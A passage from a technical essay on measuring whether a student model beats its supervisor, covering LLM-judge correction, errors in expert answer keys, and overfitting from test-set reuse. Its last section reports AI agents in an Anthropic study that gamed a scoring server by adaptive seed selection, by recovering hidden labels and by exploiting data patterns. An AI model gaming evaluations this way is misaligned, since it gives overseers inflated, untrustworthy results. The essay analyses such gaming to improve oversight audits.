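marked right = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity).

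Solving for the accuracy gives

accuracy = (marked right + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The judge in the first example has a sensitivity of 94.7% and a specificity of 60%, and it marks 81% of answers as right. The formula gives (0.81 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.947 + 0.60 − 1), or 75%.

This is the correct answer, but the method uses gold labels inefficiently. With 200 random gold labels, its standard error is about 4.1 points, compared with 3.1 points from using those labels without the judge. The error is larger because the method divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as *Youden's J*. J is 0.55 here, so the division nearly doubles any error in the numerator. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if a student is 75% accurate, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct about 88% of the time before it improves on gold labels alone.

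In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that even plain PPI has lower variance than error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using about 40 to 50 gold labels for each pair. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI and 76 to 96 points wide with error-rate correction.

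Error-rate correction, the older method, has an advantage when the gold labels are not a random sample of the pool. Suppose the experts in the first example had labelled equal numbers of right and wrong answers in order to study the judge's mistakes. The judge would mark 67.3% of these as right when only 50% are, an apparent bias of 17.3 points, and plain PPI would put the student's accuracy at about 64% instead of 75%. Error-rate correction would still give 75%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same in the gold set and the pool. An auditor who draws the gold items at random, or weights them by their selection probabilities, can use PPI.

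A judge's error rates can also help an auditor certify that failures are below a given limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) translate the limit into a maximum share of answers that the judge may flag, then lower that maximum to allow for uncertainty about the judge. They find that whether this test has more power than one using the human labels alone depends on the judge's quality, and that knowing the judge's error rates exactly, rather than estimating them, makes a large difference.

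This difference matters most for rare errors. Suppose a student makes serious errors in 0.5% of its answers, and the auditor wants to show that the rate is below 1%. A judge that catches 90% of these errors and wrongly flags 2% of the other answers would flag 2.4% of all answers, mostly false alarms. To have an even chance of passing the student, the auditor would need nearly 3,000 random gold labels to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely enough, compared with about 900 if experts checked random answers without the judge. The judge would be more useful for choosing which answers the experts check.

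### When correction makes the comparison worse

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them for every model can fail, even though both describe the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how, using a comparison of Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead, in percentage points with 95% intervals, with Mistral Large as the judge.

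| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error rates from one model, used for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate error rates for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Tuned PPI | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction turned a real lead into an apparent deficit of 33 points, with an interval far from zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Shared correction treats this difference in grading as a difference between the models and magnifies it by dividing by J. Tuned PPI found the right winner but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. With a judge this weak, tuned PPI relies almost entirely on the gold labels, so an unrepresentative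 gold sample could explain the error.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, but treats them as warning signs, not proof that a correction is safe. In mathematics, the difference in J was not statistically significant, and the shared correction still gave the wrong sign.

An auditor measuring a gain can usually avoid this problem without extra expert labeling. On yes/no or multiple-choice questions, the auditor can grade both the student's answer and the supervisor's with one gold label, and so can correct the judge separately for each. For essays or computer programs, experts have to grade the two answers separately, which makes it more tempting to use one correction for both.

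### Biases that more judgments cannot reveal

Asking a judge to rate the same answer several times may reveal little about how reliable it is. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with 52,500 judgments from seven models, each of which rated every item ten times. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten ratings contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudged an answer once usually misjudged it again.

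Standard methods for estimating error rates without gold labels assume that repeated ratings are independent. When Zhang and Martinez applied such a method, it underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 settings they tried. Accounting for correlation between ratings improved the estimates considerably. But without gold labels, no version of the method can detect a judge that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, because its ratings look the same as those of a good judge with the labels "right" and "wrong" swapped.

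*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with judges that compare pairs of answers. These judges often favor longer or more elaborate answers, and a common remedy is to estimate the size of this preference and subtract it. But long answers may keep winning either because the judge is biased toward length or because they are better, and the comparisons fit both explanations equally well. In 48 sets of real judgments, the comparisons gave no information about how to divide the effect between the two, even with 26 times as many of them.

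The software still produces a "debiased" score, because it assumes that length and quality are unrelated. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the correction helped when this was roughly true. It did harm when the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold, which was between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the setup, because it then removed real differences in quality.

They offer two solutions. One is to test the correction on a few gold labels and apply it only if it brings the judge's judgments closer to those labels. With at least ten gold labels, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 decisions, although the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. The other is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that any preference between them must be bias. This works for length and formatting, which an auditor can change without affecting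 whether the answer is right. It can't expose a misconception that the judge shares with the supervisor, because removing the misconception would change the answer.

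## Getting labels that deserve trust

The methods for correcting a cheap judge's bias all assume that the experts' verdicts are right. On difficult questions, experts make many mistakes, including some that the supervisor also makes. These shared mistakes can hide a real gain, no matter how many labels the developer buys.

### How experts make gold labels

Usually, several experts answer a question independently and an adjudicator settles their differences. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this procedure to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several leading models then attempted each question up to eight times, and in-house experts weighed the specialists' judgments against the models' answers. When a question had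 a fixable flaw, two teams independently proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them.

The reviewers could also leave a question unresolved, and they did so for 689. An audit needs this option, because an unsure expert who has to pick an answer produces a label that looks certain. But unresolved questions still cost money. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of solutions with expert annotations for research on oversight. Experts marked 382 of 396 items in one science set as clear enough to use, but only 222 of 319 in a medical set. At the medical rate, an auditor who needs 463 usable labels should plan for about 665 questions. The experts should decide which questions to discard before they see anyone's answer.

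Expert labeling mainly requires time. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists check claims in long research reports written by AI agents. Checking 944 claims took over 400 hours, or about 25 minutes each, including several rounds of re-checking. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem in that mathematics benchmark takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

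If experts charge $100 an hour and each label takes 25 minutes, the 463 random labels in the running example would cost about $19,000, and the 70 labels on disagreements about $2,900. At eight hours per label, they would cost about $370,000 and $56,000. For comparison, annotating the legal contracts in CUAD cost about $3,900 per contract.

Experts can save time by starting from their own earlier work. Many contributors to TheoPhysEval took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its parameters. They could reuse their own code, while anyone else would have to find the paper, reconstruct the calculation and adapt it.

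### How often the answer key is wrong

Huang and colleagues measured expert accuracy directly by hiding claims with known answers among the ones to be checked. Experts got 60.8% of the hidden claims right, even though each had published at least one first-author paper in the relevant field and full pay depended on passing these tests. Most of the hidden claims contained a planted error designed to be realistic, so experts probably do better on ordinary claims.

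FrontierMath suggests that a second review can miss most of the errors the first one missed. Epoch AI had mathematicians re-review a random subsample, and they found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released that June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. Some of the fixes may have been minor, but the first estimate was clearly much too low.

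Other test sets have similar problems. *SALUS* (2026) manually checked 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and found 68 wrong (34%). BIRD's maintainers later reviewed the benchmark and left 47 of those 68 unchanged. Zhai and colleagues reviewed Humanity's Last Exam and accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions as originally released. They revised another 1,143, though some of these had errors only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores.

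Easier questions tend to have more accurate answer keys. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) describes using models to check 4,308 questions with fixed answers. The check found errors in 5.1% of them, and error rates ranged from 0.1% for a set of reasoning puzzles to 13.4% for a set of web questions whose answers can go out of date.

Errors in an answer key do the most damage when the model being graded is better than the person who wrote the key. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several of their physics problems. They consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case the model's answer matched the corrected one, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

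Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. Physicists examined 308 apparent failures on six benchmarks and blamed the question or its answer key for 194, the automatic grader for 95 and the model for only 19. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same number. The physicists could read the model's responses while judging, so a persuasive derivation may have swayed some of them, but probably not often enough to change the overall conclusion.

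Strong models fare badly against imperfect answer keys because wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose a random 5% of the labels on a yes/no task are wrong. A model that is right 75% of the time will appear to fail 27.5% of the questions, and the label is wrong in about one in seven of those failures. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the label is wrong in half of the apparent failures.

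### What random label errors cost

In the running example, a wrong label on a question where the student and the supervisor disagree gives the win to the wrong side. If the student really wins a share *q* of the disagreements and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, the student's measured share of wins is

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*.

Putting this in place of *q* in the formula for the gain, *d* × (2*q* − 1), gives

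measured gain = (1 − 2*e*) × true gain.

The disagreement rate *d* stays at 15%, because one of the two answers always matches the label, right or wrong. With 5% label errors, the five-point gain shrinks to 4.5 points, and the sample-size formula becomes

n = 7.84 × (0.15 − 0.045²)/0.045² = 573.

| Labels that are wrong | Measured gain | Random labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 points | 463 |
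| 5% | 4.5 points | 573 |
| 10% | 4.0 points | 727 |
| 20% | 3.0 points | 1,299 |
| 30% | 2.0 points | 2,933 |

An auditor who labels only disagreements needs about 86 labels if 5% of them are wrong, compared with 70 if none are. Random errors shrink the measured gain but don't reverse its sign, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

Experts' labeling mistakes do more harm when the auditor is looking for rare, serious errors. If experts wrongly report a serious error in 0.5% of sound answers, a flawless student has only a 22% chance of a clean result on 300 answers. Experts can also miss serious errors, which makes a clean result weaker evidence. If they notice a share *s* of the serious errors they see, a clean sample of *n* answers limits the true rate to about 3/(*sn*) instead of 3/*n*. If they notice 80%, ruling out a 1% rate takes 375 labels instead of 300.

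### Errors that experts share with the supervisor

Suppose instead that the experts sometimes repeat the supervisor's mistakes. They may have learned from the same textbooks, or the supervisor may have learned from people like them. In the running example, only the student is right on 10% of the questions. If the experts side with the supervisor on a quarter of these, the audit records 2.5% of the pool as supervisor wins instead of student wins:

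| | True share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student right | 10% | 7.5% |
| Only the supervisor right | 5% | 7.5% |
| Gain | +5 points | 0 |

Each such error counts twice, because the student loses a win and the supervisor gains one. If the experts repeat the supervisor's mistake on a share *s* of the questions that only the student gets right, and those questions make up a share *b* of the pool, then

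measured gain = true gain − 2*sb*.

In this example, only 2.5% of all labels are wrong. Random errors at that rate would have reduced the gain from 5 points to 4.75, but shared errors erase it. Buying more labels only narrows the confidence interval around zero. If the experts repeated the supervisor's mistake on half of these questions, the student would appear 5 points worse than its supervisor.

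Experts can also hide copying by making the same mistakes as the student and supervisor. Suppose the student and supervisor both get 20% of the pool wrong, and the experts make the same mistake on a quarter of those questions. The audit will then count 5% of the pool as correct answers from both. The gain doesn't change, but the student and supervisor appear to share errors on 15% of the pool instead of 20%.

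Experts can also share the *student's* errors, for example by consulting a model similar to the student. The supervisor is right and the student is wrong on 5% of the questions. If the experts adopted the student's wrong answer on 40% of these, the measured gain would be nine points instead of five.

It can be hard to tell which of these is happening. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answer keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key that Claude flagged. On 94 questions, none of the twelve models tested matched the key and at least eight gave the same other answer. The reviewer rejected the key on 59 of these, and on 45 its own answer was the one the models had agreed on. The models may have been right, but an auditing model may also share their misconceptions. A doctor working from clinical sources, without a model's help, would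 be better placed to decide.

### Blind answers and fair re-checks

The best protection against shared errors is to have experts answer before they see the supervisor's answer. In Huang and colleagues' study, experts gave their own verdicts, then saw an AI agent's verdict and evidence and could change their minds. The first-round results on the hidden test claims, shown in the table, illustrate why experts should answer first.

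| Expert's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Share of claims | What the expert did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 28% | Corrected the mistake in four cases out of five |
| Right | Wrong | 16% | Switched to the wrong verdict in one case out of six |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | Never corrected the mistake |

Seeing the agent's work helped overall. Expert accuracy rose from 60.8% to about 80% in that round, and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents. But the cases in which experts gave up a correct verdict can distort a comparison with the supervisor. If the supervisor's answers misled experts at the same rate of one in six, the five-point gain in the running example would be measured as about 1.5 points. The last row is also worrying, because experts never corrected a mistake they shared with the agent.

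A sensible compromise is to record each expert's blind answer first, then show them the student's and supervisor's answers and reasoning, in random order and without names. The expert can then use the evidence without knowing which side gave it.

The auditor should also re-check every question that the student appears to fail, since a strong student's apparent failures often come from errors in the answer key. But re-checking *only* the failures biases the result in the student's favor. In the running example with 5% random label errors, a perfect re-check restores every win that the student wrongly lost. But on the 5% of questions where only the supervisor is right, one label in twenty wrongly credits the student, and the re-check misses these errors. The measured gain is therefore 5.5 points. In general, the bias is 2*ec*, where *c* is the share of questions that only the supervisor gets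 right. If the student and supervisor were equally accurate, and each was the only one right on 7.5% of the questions, a key with 20% errors would give the student a false lead of three points.

The risk is smaller when answers are hard to guess. A wrong numerical key rarely matches a wrong numerical answer, so in TheoPhysEval few mistakes could have passed as correct unless the model and the expert made the same error.

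Ansari and colleagues' results may show some of this bias. For four of their six benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, removing the flawed questions raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score by 31 points, Claude Fable 5's by 29 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 24. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed-matter problems, the physicists checked every question, and GPT-5.6-Sol gained the least of the three (26 points, against 32 and 28). Other differences between the benchmarks could also explain this.

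CMT-Benchmark also shows that checking only the questions a model fails can miss many flaws. Thirty of its 50 questions were flawed, yet graders had marked 61% of GPT-5.6-Sol's original attempts correct. Since only 40% of the questions were sound, at least 21% of the attempts must have been marked correct on flawed questions. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark for questions about long documents, acknowledges the same limitation. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently and got no credit for, so the error rate of the whole set remains unknown.

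To measure the gain fairly, the auditor needs to re-check every disagreement, whichever side the first label favored. Measuring shared errors also requires re-checking a random sample of the agreements. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real-life conversations, used a similar two-sided check on a model's audit. People confirmed 34 of 40 items the model had flagged and found nothing wrong in 50 it had not flagged. By the rule of three, up to 6% of the unflagged items could still be defective.

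### A second opinion or a new question?

Giving a random subsample of questions to a second expert shows how common random errors are. If two experts err independently, each at rate *e*, they disagree on a yes/no question with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Ten disagreements in 100 questions imply an error rate of about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10%. The auditor can then divide the measured gain by 1 − 2*e* to undo the shrinkage. Comparing the two experts' labels can't reveal errors they share, so the estimate is a lower limit on the labels' error rate.

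Related questions also provide less evidence than independent ones when a re-check finds no errors. *VeRA* (2026) describes an expert audit of 209 automatically generated variants of mathematics problems, all of which passed. If the variants are treated as independent, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%. But variants generated by the same program can share a mistake, and counting each of the 149 such families once raises the limit to 2.0%.

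Whether to get a second opinion on *every* question depends on its price. If a second expert answers each question independently and a third breaks ties, the error rate falls from *e* to 3*e*² − 2*e*³, so the audit needs fewer questions but more opinions on each. The last column gives the highest price of a second opinion, as a share of the cost of a new labelled question, at which this saves money in the running example.

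| Error rate of one expert | Questions, one opinion each | Questions, two or three opinions each | Highest worthwhile price of an extra opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 573 | 477 | 18% |
| 10% | 727 | 520 | 34% |
| 20% | 1,299 | 742 | 57% |

If a second opinion costs as much as labeling a new question, the new question is always the better use of the budget. But a second opinion can be much cheaper, because the reviewer can build on earlier work. By Huang and colleagues' figures, re-checking a claim took about 55% as long as the first check in one round and about 30% as long in the next two. The initial error rate was near 40%, so those re-checks were well worth doing. New questions can also be expensive. An auditor who labels only disagreements needs nearly seven new answers from the supervisor to find one more disagreement, which is expensive if the supervisor is a person.

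The table assumes that errors are random. If the first experts share the supervisor's misconceptions, adding new questions will not help, and the auditor needs second opinions from people with a different background.

### Labels that only rule answers out

Some questions are beyond any single expert. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but can still be sure that it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* how to estimate accuracy from such partial knowledge. For a multiple-choice question with *K* options, the auditor picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is correct. A yes gives an ordinary gold label, and a no gives a *complementary label*, which rules out that option.

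A right answer never matches the ruled-out option, and a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If a model avoids the ruled-out option on a share *r* of the questions, its accuracy is therefore

accuracy = (*K* − 1)*r* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, a model that is right 75% of the time avoids the ruled-out option 91.7% of the time, and 3 × 0.917 − 2 gives back 75%.

Each of these labels carries less information than an ordinary one. Matching the precision of *n* ordinary labels takes

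*n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/accuracy)

complementary labels. With four options and 75% accuracy, that is about 3.7 for each ordinary label, so 733 would replace 200. With 16 options and a model that is right only 20% of the time, it is 71. Yin and colleagues also combine both kinds of label, weighting each estimate by its precision, and this usually gave less variable results than either kind alone.

The same method can estimate the gain, which equals *K* − 1 times the difference between how often the labels rule out the supervisor's answer and how often they rule out the student's. If the running example had four options and the same pattern of wins and losses, detecting the five-point gain would take about 1,400 complementary labels instead of 463 ordinary ones. On a yes/no question, ruling out one answer identifies the correct one, so complementary labels offer no advantage over ordinary ones.

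Yin and colleagues generated their complementary labels from known answers, so their experiments test the formula but not how accurately specialists would label. The formula multiplies labeling mistakes by *K* − 1, so the estimate is sensitive to them. If specialists wrongly reject the correct option in 2% of these labels, the estimated accuracy in the four-option example falls from 75% to 71%.

If specialists really can confirm or reject their own option, an auditor with only one student to test could consult the specialist responsible for the option the student chose, and one reply would settle whether the student was right. But choosing the option at random produces labels that work for any later model, and it keeps the specialist from learning what the student answered.

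### Answers that arrive later or come from a machine

Later events settle some questions. A forecast comes true or not, a biopsy confirms a diagnosis, and a repaired program keeps running or crashes. These outcomes don't depend on what experts believe, so they can expose a misconception that the experts share with the supervisor. The auditor must record the experts' and the supervisor's answers before the outcome is known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a model on research projects that finished after its training data ends, which gives the same benefit without the wait.

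Outcomes are often noisy, however. The better of two treatments can still fail in a particular patient. If the better choice turns out worse 30% of the time, this has the same effect as a 30% label error rate. The measured gain shrinks from five points to two, and the auditor needs 2,933 outcomes.

Outcomes can also be missing in a biased way. If a company carries out only the proposals its supervisor approves, it will never learn how the rejected ones would have turned out, including those where the student was right to disagree. Carrying out a small random share of the rejected proposals, where safe, would fix this.

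In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check work that no expert could have produced. Epoch AI selected 68 open problems and stated them in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of a proof. This saves experts the great deal of time they would need to check an ordinary written proof, but the result can be trusted only if the problem is stated correctly. Fifty of the statements came from an existing collection, AI wrote the other 18, and Epoch AI warns that some may contain errors.

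### From questions experts can check to questions they cannot

When none of these methods applies, the developer can only measure the gain on questions that experts can settle and hope that it is similar on the rest. The questions experts can settle are not a random sample of the pool. Among the HLE questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues' reviewers could settle more than 95% of the answers in mathematics and biology, but only about a quarter to a third in physics, engineering and the humanities. An audit that used only the settled questions would mostly measure the student's performance in mathematics and biology.

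The developer can count how often the student and supervisor disagree even on questions that nobody can answer, and that rate limits how wrong the extrapolation can be. Suppose experts can settle 80% of the pool, the student beats the supervisor by five points on those questions, and the two disagree on 15% of the remaining yes/no questions. If the student were wrong in all of those disagreements, its overall gain would be one point, and if it were right in all of them, seven. Leaving sampling error aside, the student is certain to be ahead if experts can settle more than three quarters of the pool. If the disagreement rate on the unsettled questions were 30%, experts would have to settle more than 86%.

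To narrow that range, the auditor has to assume how the gain changes with difficulty, and can test that assumption on questions that experts can still check. The auditor sorts these questions by how long experts needed, predicts the gain in the hardest group from the easier ones, and then has experts label the hardest group to check the prediction. A gain that averages five points might be eight on easy questions, five on medium ones and two on hard ones, and it could be negative on questions harder still. Detecting the drop from eight points to two takes about 640 random labels in each of the easy and hard groups, or around 90 if experts label only disagreements.

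The evidence on whether results carry over is mixed. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments on chess, student models recovered much less of the performance gap when the supervisor was far smaller than the student. A gain measured with a supervisor nearly as capable as the student may therefore overstate the gain with a much weaker supervisor. Similarly, most methods that predict benchmark scores from a few questions became unreliable on models stronger than the ones used to build the methods.

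The comparison is more direct in physics. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5% on the corrected version of CritPt, a set of advanced problems with definite answers. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents of a kind that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics, but the agents did not fully solve any of them. Chandra and colleagues similarly observe that current agents are excellent at well-posed calculations but poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard and at choosing interesting problems.

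## Keeping the audit set from becoming a training target

All the label counts so far assume that the audit set had no influence on the student, which rarely stays true for long. A developer usually trains many students with different methods, settings and random seeds, scores each one on the audit set and keeps the best. The chosen student's score is then too high, even if every label is right and nobody has cheated.

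Suppose a developer trains 100 students that are all exactly as accurate as the supervisor, and each disagrees with it on 15% of questions. With 500 random labels, the standard error of each student's measured gain is the square root of 0.15/500, or 1.73 points. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the best student will appear to lead the supervisor by an average of 2.51 × 1.73 = 4.3 points. A 95% interval around that lead runs from 0.9 to 7.7 points and excludes the true value of zero. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the 100 students will show a statistically significant lead.

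This calculation treats the 100 measured gains as independent, which exaggerates the problem. Students that start from the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a lucky sample raises all their scores by similar amounts. If their measured gains have a correlation of ρ, the winner's false lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to 3.1 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.4 points at 0.9. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

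Choosing the student with the best score is still worthwhile when the students really differ. If their true gains vary as much as the sampling error does, the top scorer among 100 will appear about 6.1 points better than the average student but will really be about 3.1 points better.

### Fixed lists and feedback

The correction requires few extra labels if the developer lists all the candidates before scoring any. Dividing the permitted false positive rate by the number of candidates keeps the overall rate at its usual level. The table shows how far the best student appears to lead the supervisor when no student is actually better, and how many labels are needed to detect a real five-point gain after the correction.

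| Students on the list | False lead of the best, 500 labels | Random labels for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 463 |
| 10 | 2.7 points | 785 |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 points | 1,410 |

Each tenfold increase in the list adds a little over 300 labels, so the requirement grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

Reuse becomes much more damaging when each score guides the next attempt, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. If 1,000 students answer 500 yes/no questions by tossing a coin, the best will score about 57%. If the developer then has the above-average half vote on each question, the vote will score about 79% on the same 500 labels, although its accuracy on new questions is still 50%. Each selected student matches the labels slightly more often than chance, and voting combines those small advantages.

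Blum and Hardt (2015) proved in *The Ladder* that a procedure of this kind can produce a false gain that grows with √(k/n), where *k* is the number of scores and *n* the number of labels. For a fixed list, the error grows only with √(log *k*/n). Mania and colleagues note that the procedure resembles the common practice of building an ensemble from selected models. Yes/no questions are the most vulnerable to this bias because the worst possible bias shrinks as the number of answer options grows, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*.

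A developer can overfit to the audit set without combining any models. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label unrelated to any of them. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations. It scored over 63% on the test set, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. Using gold labels to decide when to stop training, as in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, is a milder form of the same problem.

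### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, or the *reusable holdout*, which limits how much each score reveals. The developer may inspect the training set freely but can use the test set only through the algorithm:

1. For each model, the algorithm calculates the accuracy on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, plus some random noise, it returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two are close.
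3. Otherwise it returns the test accuracy with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise keeps any single label from having much effect on the answers, so the developer learns little about it. In the simulation with random attributes, a threshold of four points was enough to prevent the overfitting. In theory, the algorithm can score a number of models exponential in the size of the test set, as long as the number that overfit grows no faster than the square of that size.

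Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for machine learning competitions, where entrants see a public ranking and resubmit. When a new model beats the previous best score by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. An entrant who submits random variations therefore learns nothing from most of them, and each new record makes the next one less likely. With *k* submissions and *n* labels, the error of the published best score is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). In a second version, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best, so nobody has to choose it. Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating competition through this version, and the ranking hardly changed.

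These guarantees are very weak for a set of a few hundred labels. The table applies the published bounds to a developer who wants to be 95% confident that the reported accuracy is within five percentage points of the true accuracy.

| How the developer uses the set | 100 students | 1,000 students |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 1,700 labels | 2,100 labels |
| Feedback with exact scores | 250,000 | 3 million |
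| Feedback through the Ladder | 280,000 | 350,000 |
| Feedback through the reusable holdout | 5.5 million | 6.9 million |

The last row covers only the period before the first student overfits, and allowing more failures takes even more labels. For 100 students, the Ladder's guarantee is no better than the one for exact scores, and its advantage appears only with many more attempts. These are worst-case figures with loose constants, and Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. Both algorithms do much better in experiments, but the experiments by Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 test examples, so their results may not carry over to 500.

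A later analysis, *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), gives an error bound for the reusable holdout that developers can calculate directly. At 95% confidence, the bound is at least 4.5 times the threshold, however large the set. With a threshold of four points, the bound is therefore at least 18 points, which is too wide for an audit meant to detect a five-point gain.

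The reusable holdout has another problem in scalable oversight, because the training labels come from the supervisor. In the running example, the student matches 85% of the supervisor's answers but is right on only 75% of questions. This ten-point gap exceeds a four-point threshold, so every student like this one would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate can replace the training score, so a developer could use a cheap judge's corrected estimate.

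### Nine agents with unlimited scores

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which AI agents did the optimizing. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Each agent could propose ideas, write code and train models in its own sandbox, and it shared its findings with the others through a forum. The researchers removed the correct answers from the sandboxes. Agents could submit their student's predictions as often as they liked to a remote server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

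Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on a chat dataset, where the task is to predict which of two responses people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Giving each agent a different, vaguely worded starting direction helped a great deal. Without one, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, but they still reached almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

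Some of the agents' methods were sensible. One estimated how likely each of the supervisor's labels was to be correct, combined that with the student's initial prediction, and retrained on the result, reaching a PGR of 0.78. But the agents also found ways to raise the score without improving the training method. In the most extreme case, an agent repeatedly trained students with many random seeds and used the one with the best score to train the next generation. This is rapid adaptive reuse of the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, the kind developers use to make choices. Agents also recovered some of the hidden labels from the score feedback.

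Other tricks exploited patterns in the data. On mathematics problems, the most common answer was often correct, so an agent could ignore the supervisor. On programming problems, an agent grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often right. Agents also ran the programs against their own tests. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns in advance but had predicted none of these tricks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

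Capping the number of submissions helped only when the cap was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same tricks reappeared. One reason is that the winner's false lead shrinks slowly as the number of candidates falls. On 500 labels, cutting the number of independent candidates from 1,000 to 100 reduces that lead only from 5.6 to 4.3 points, and ten candidates still leave a lead of 2.7 points. A cap helps even less against a pattern in the data, because an agent can exploit it with a single submission.

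The researchers then applied two of the agents' best methods for chat preferences to the mathematics and programming datasets, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on programming, where it relied on initial predictions that the student made poorly. Much of the original improvement was therefore real, but 0.97 would have been a poor prediction for programming.

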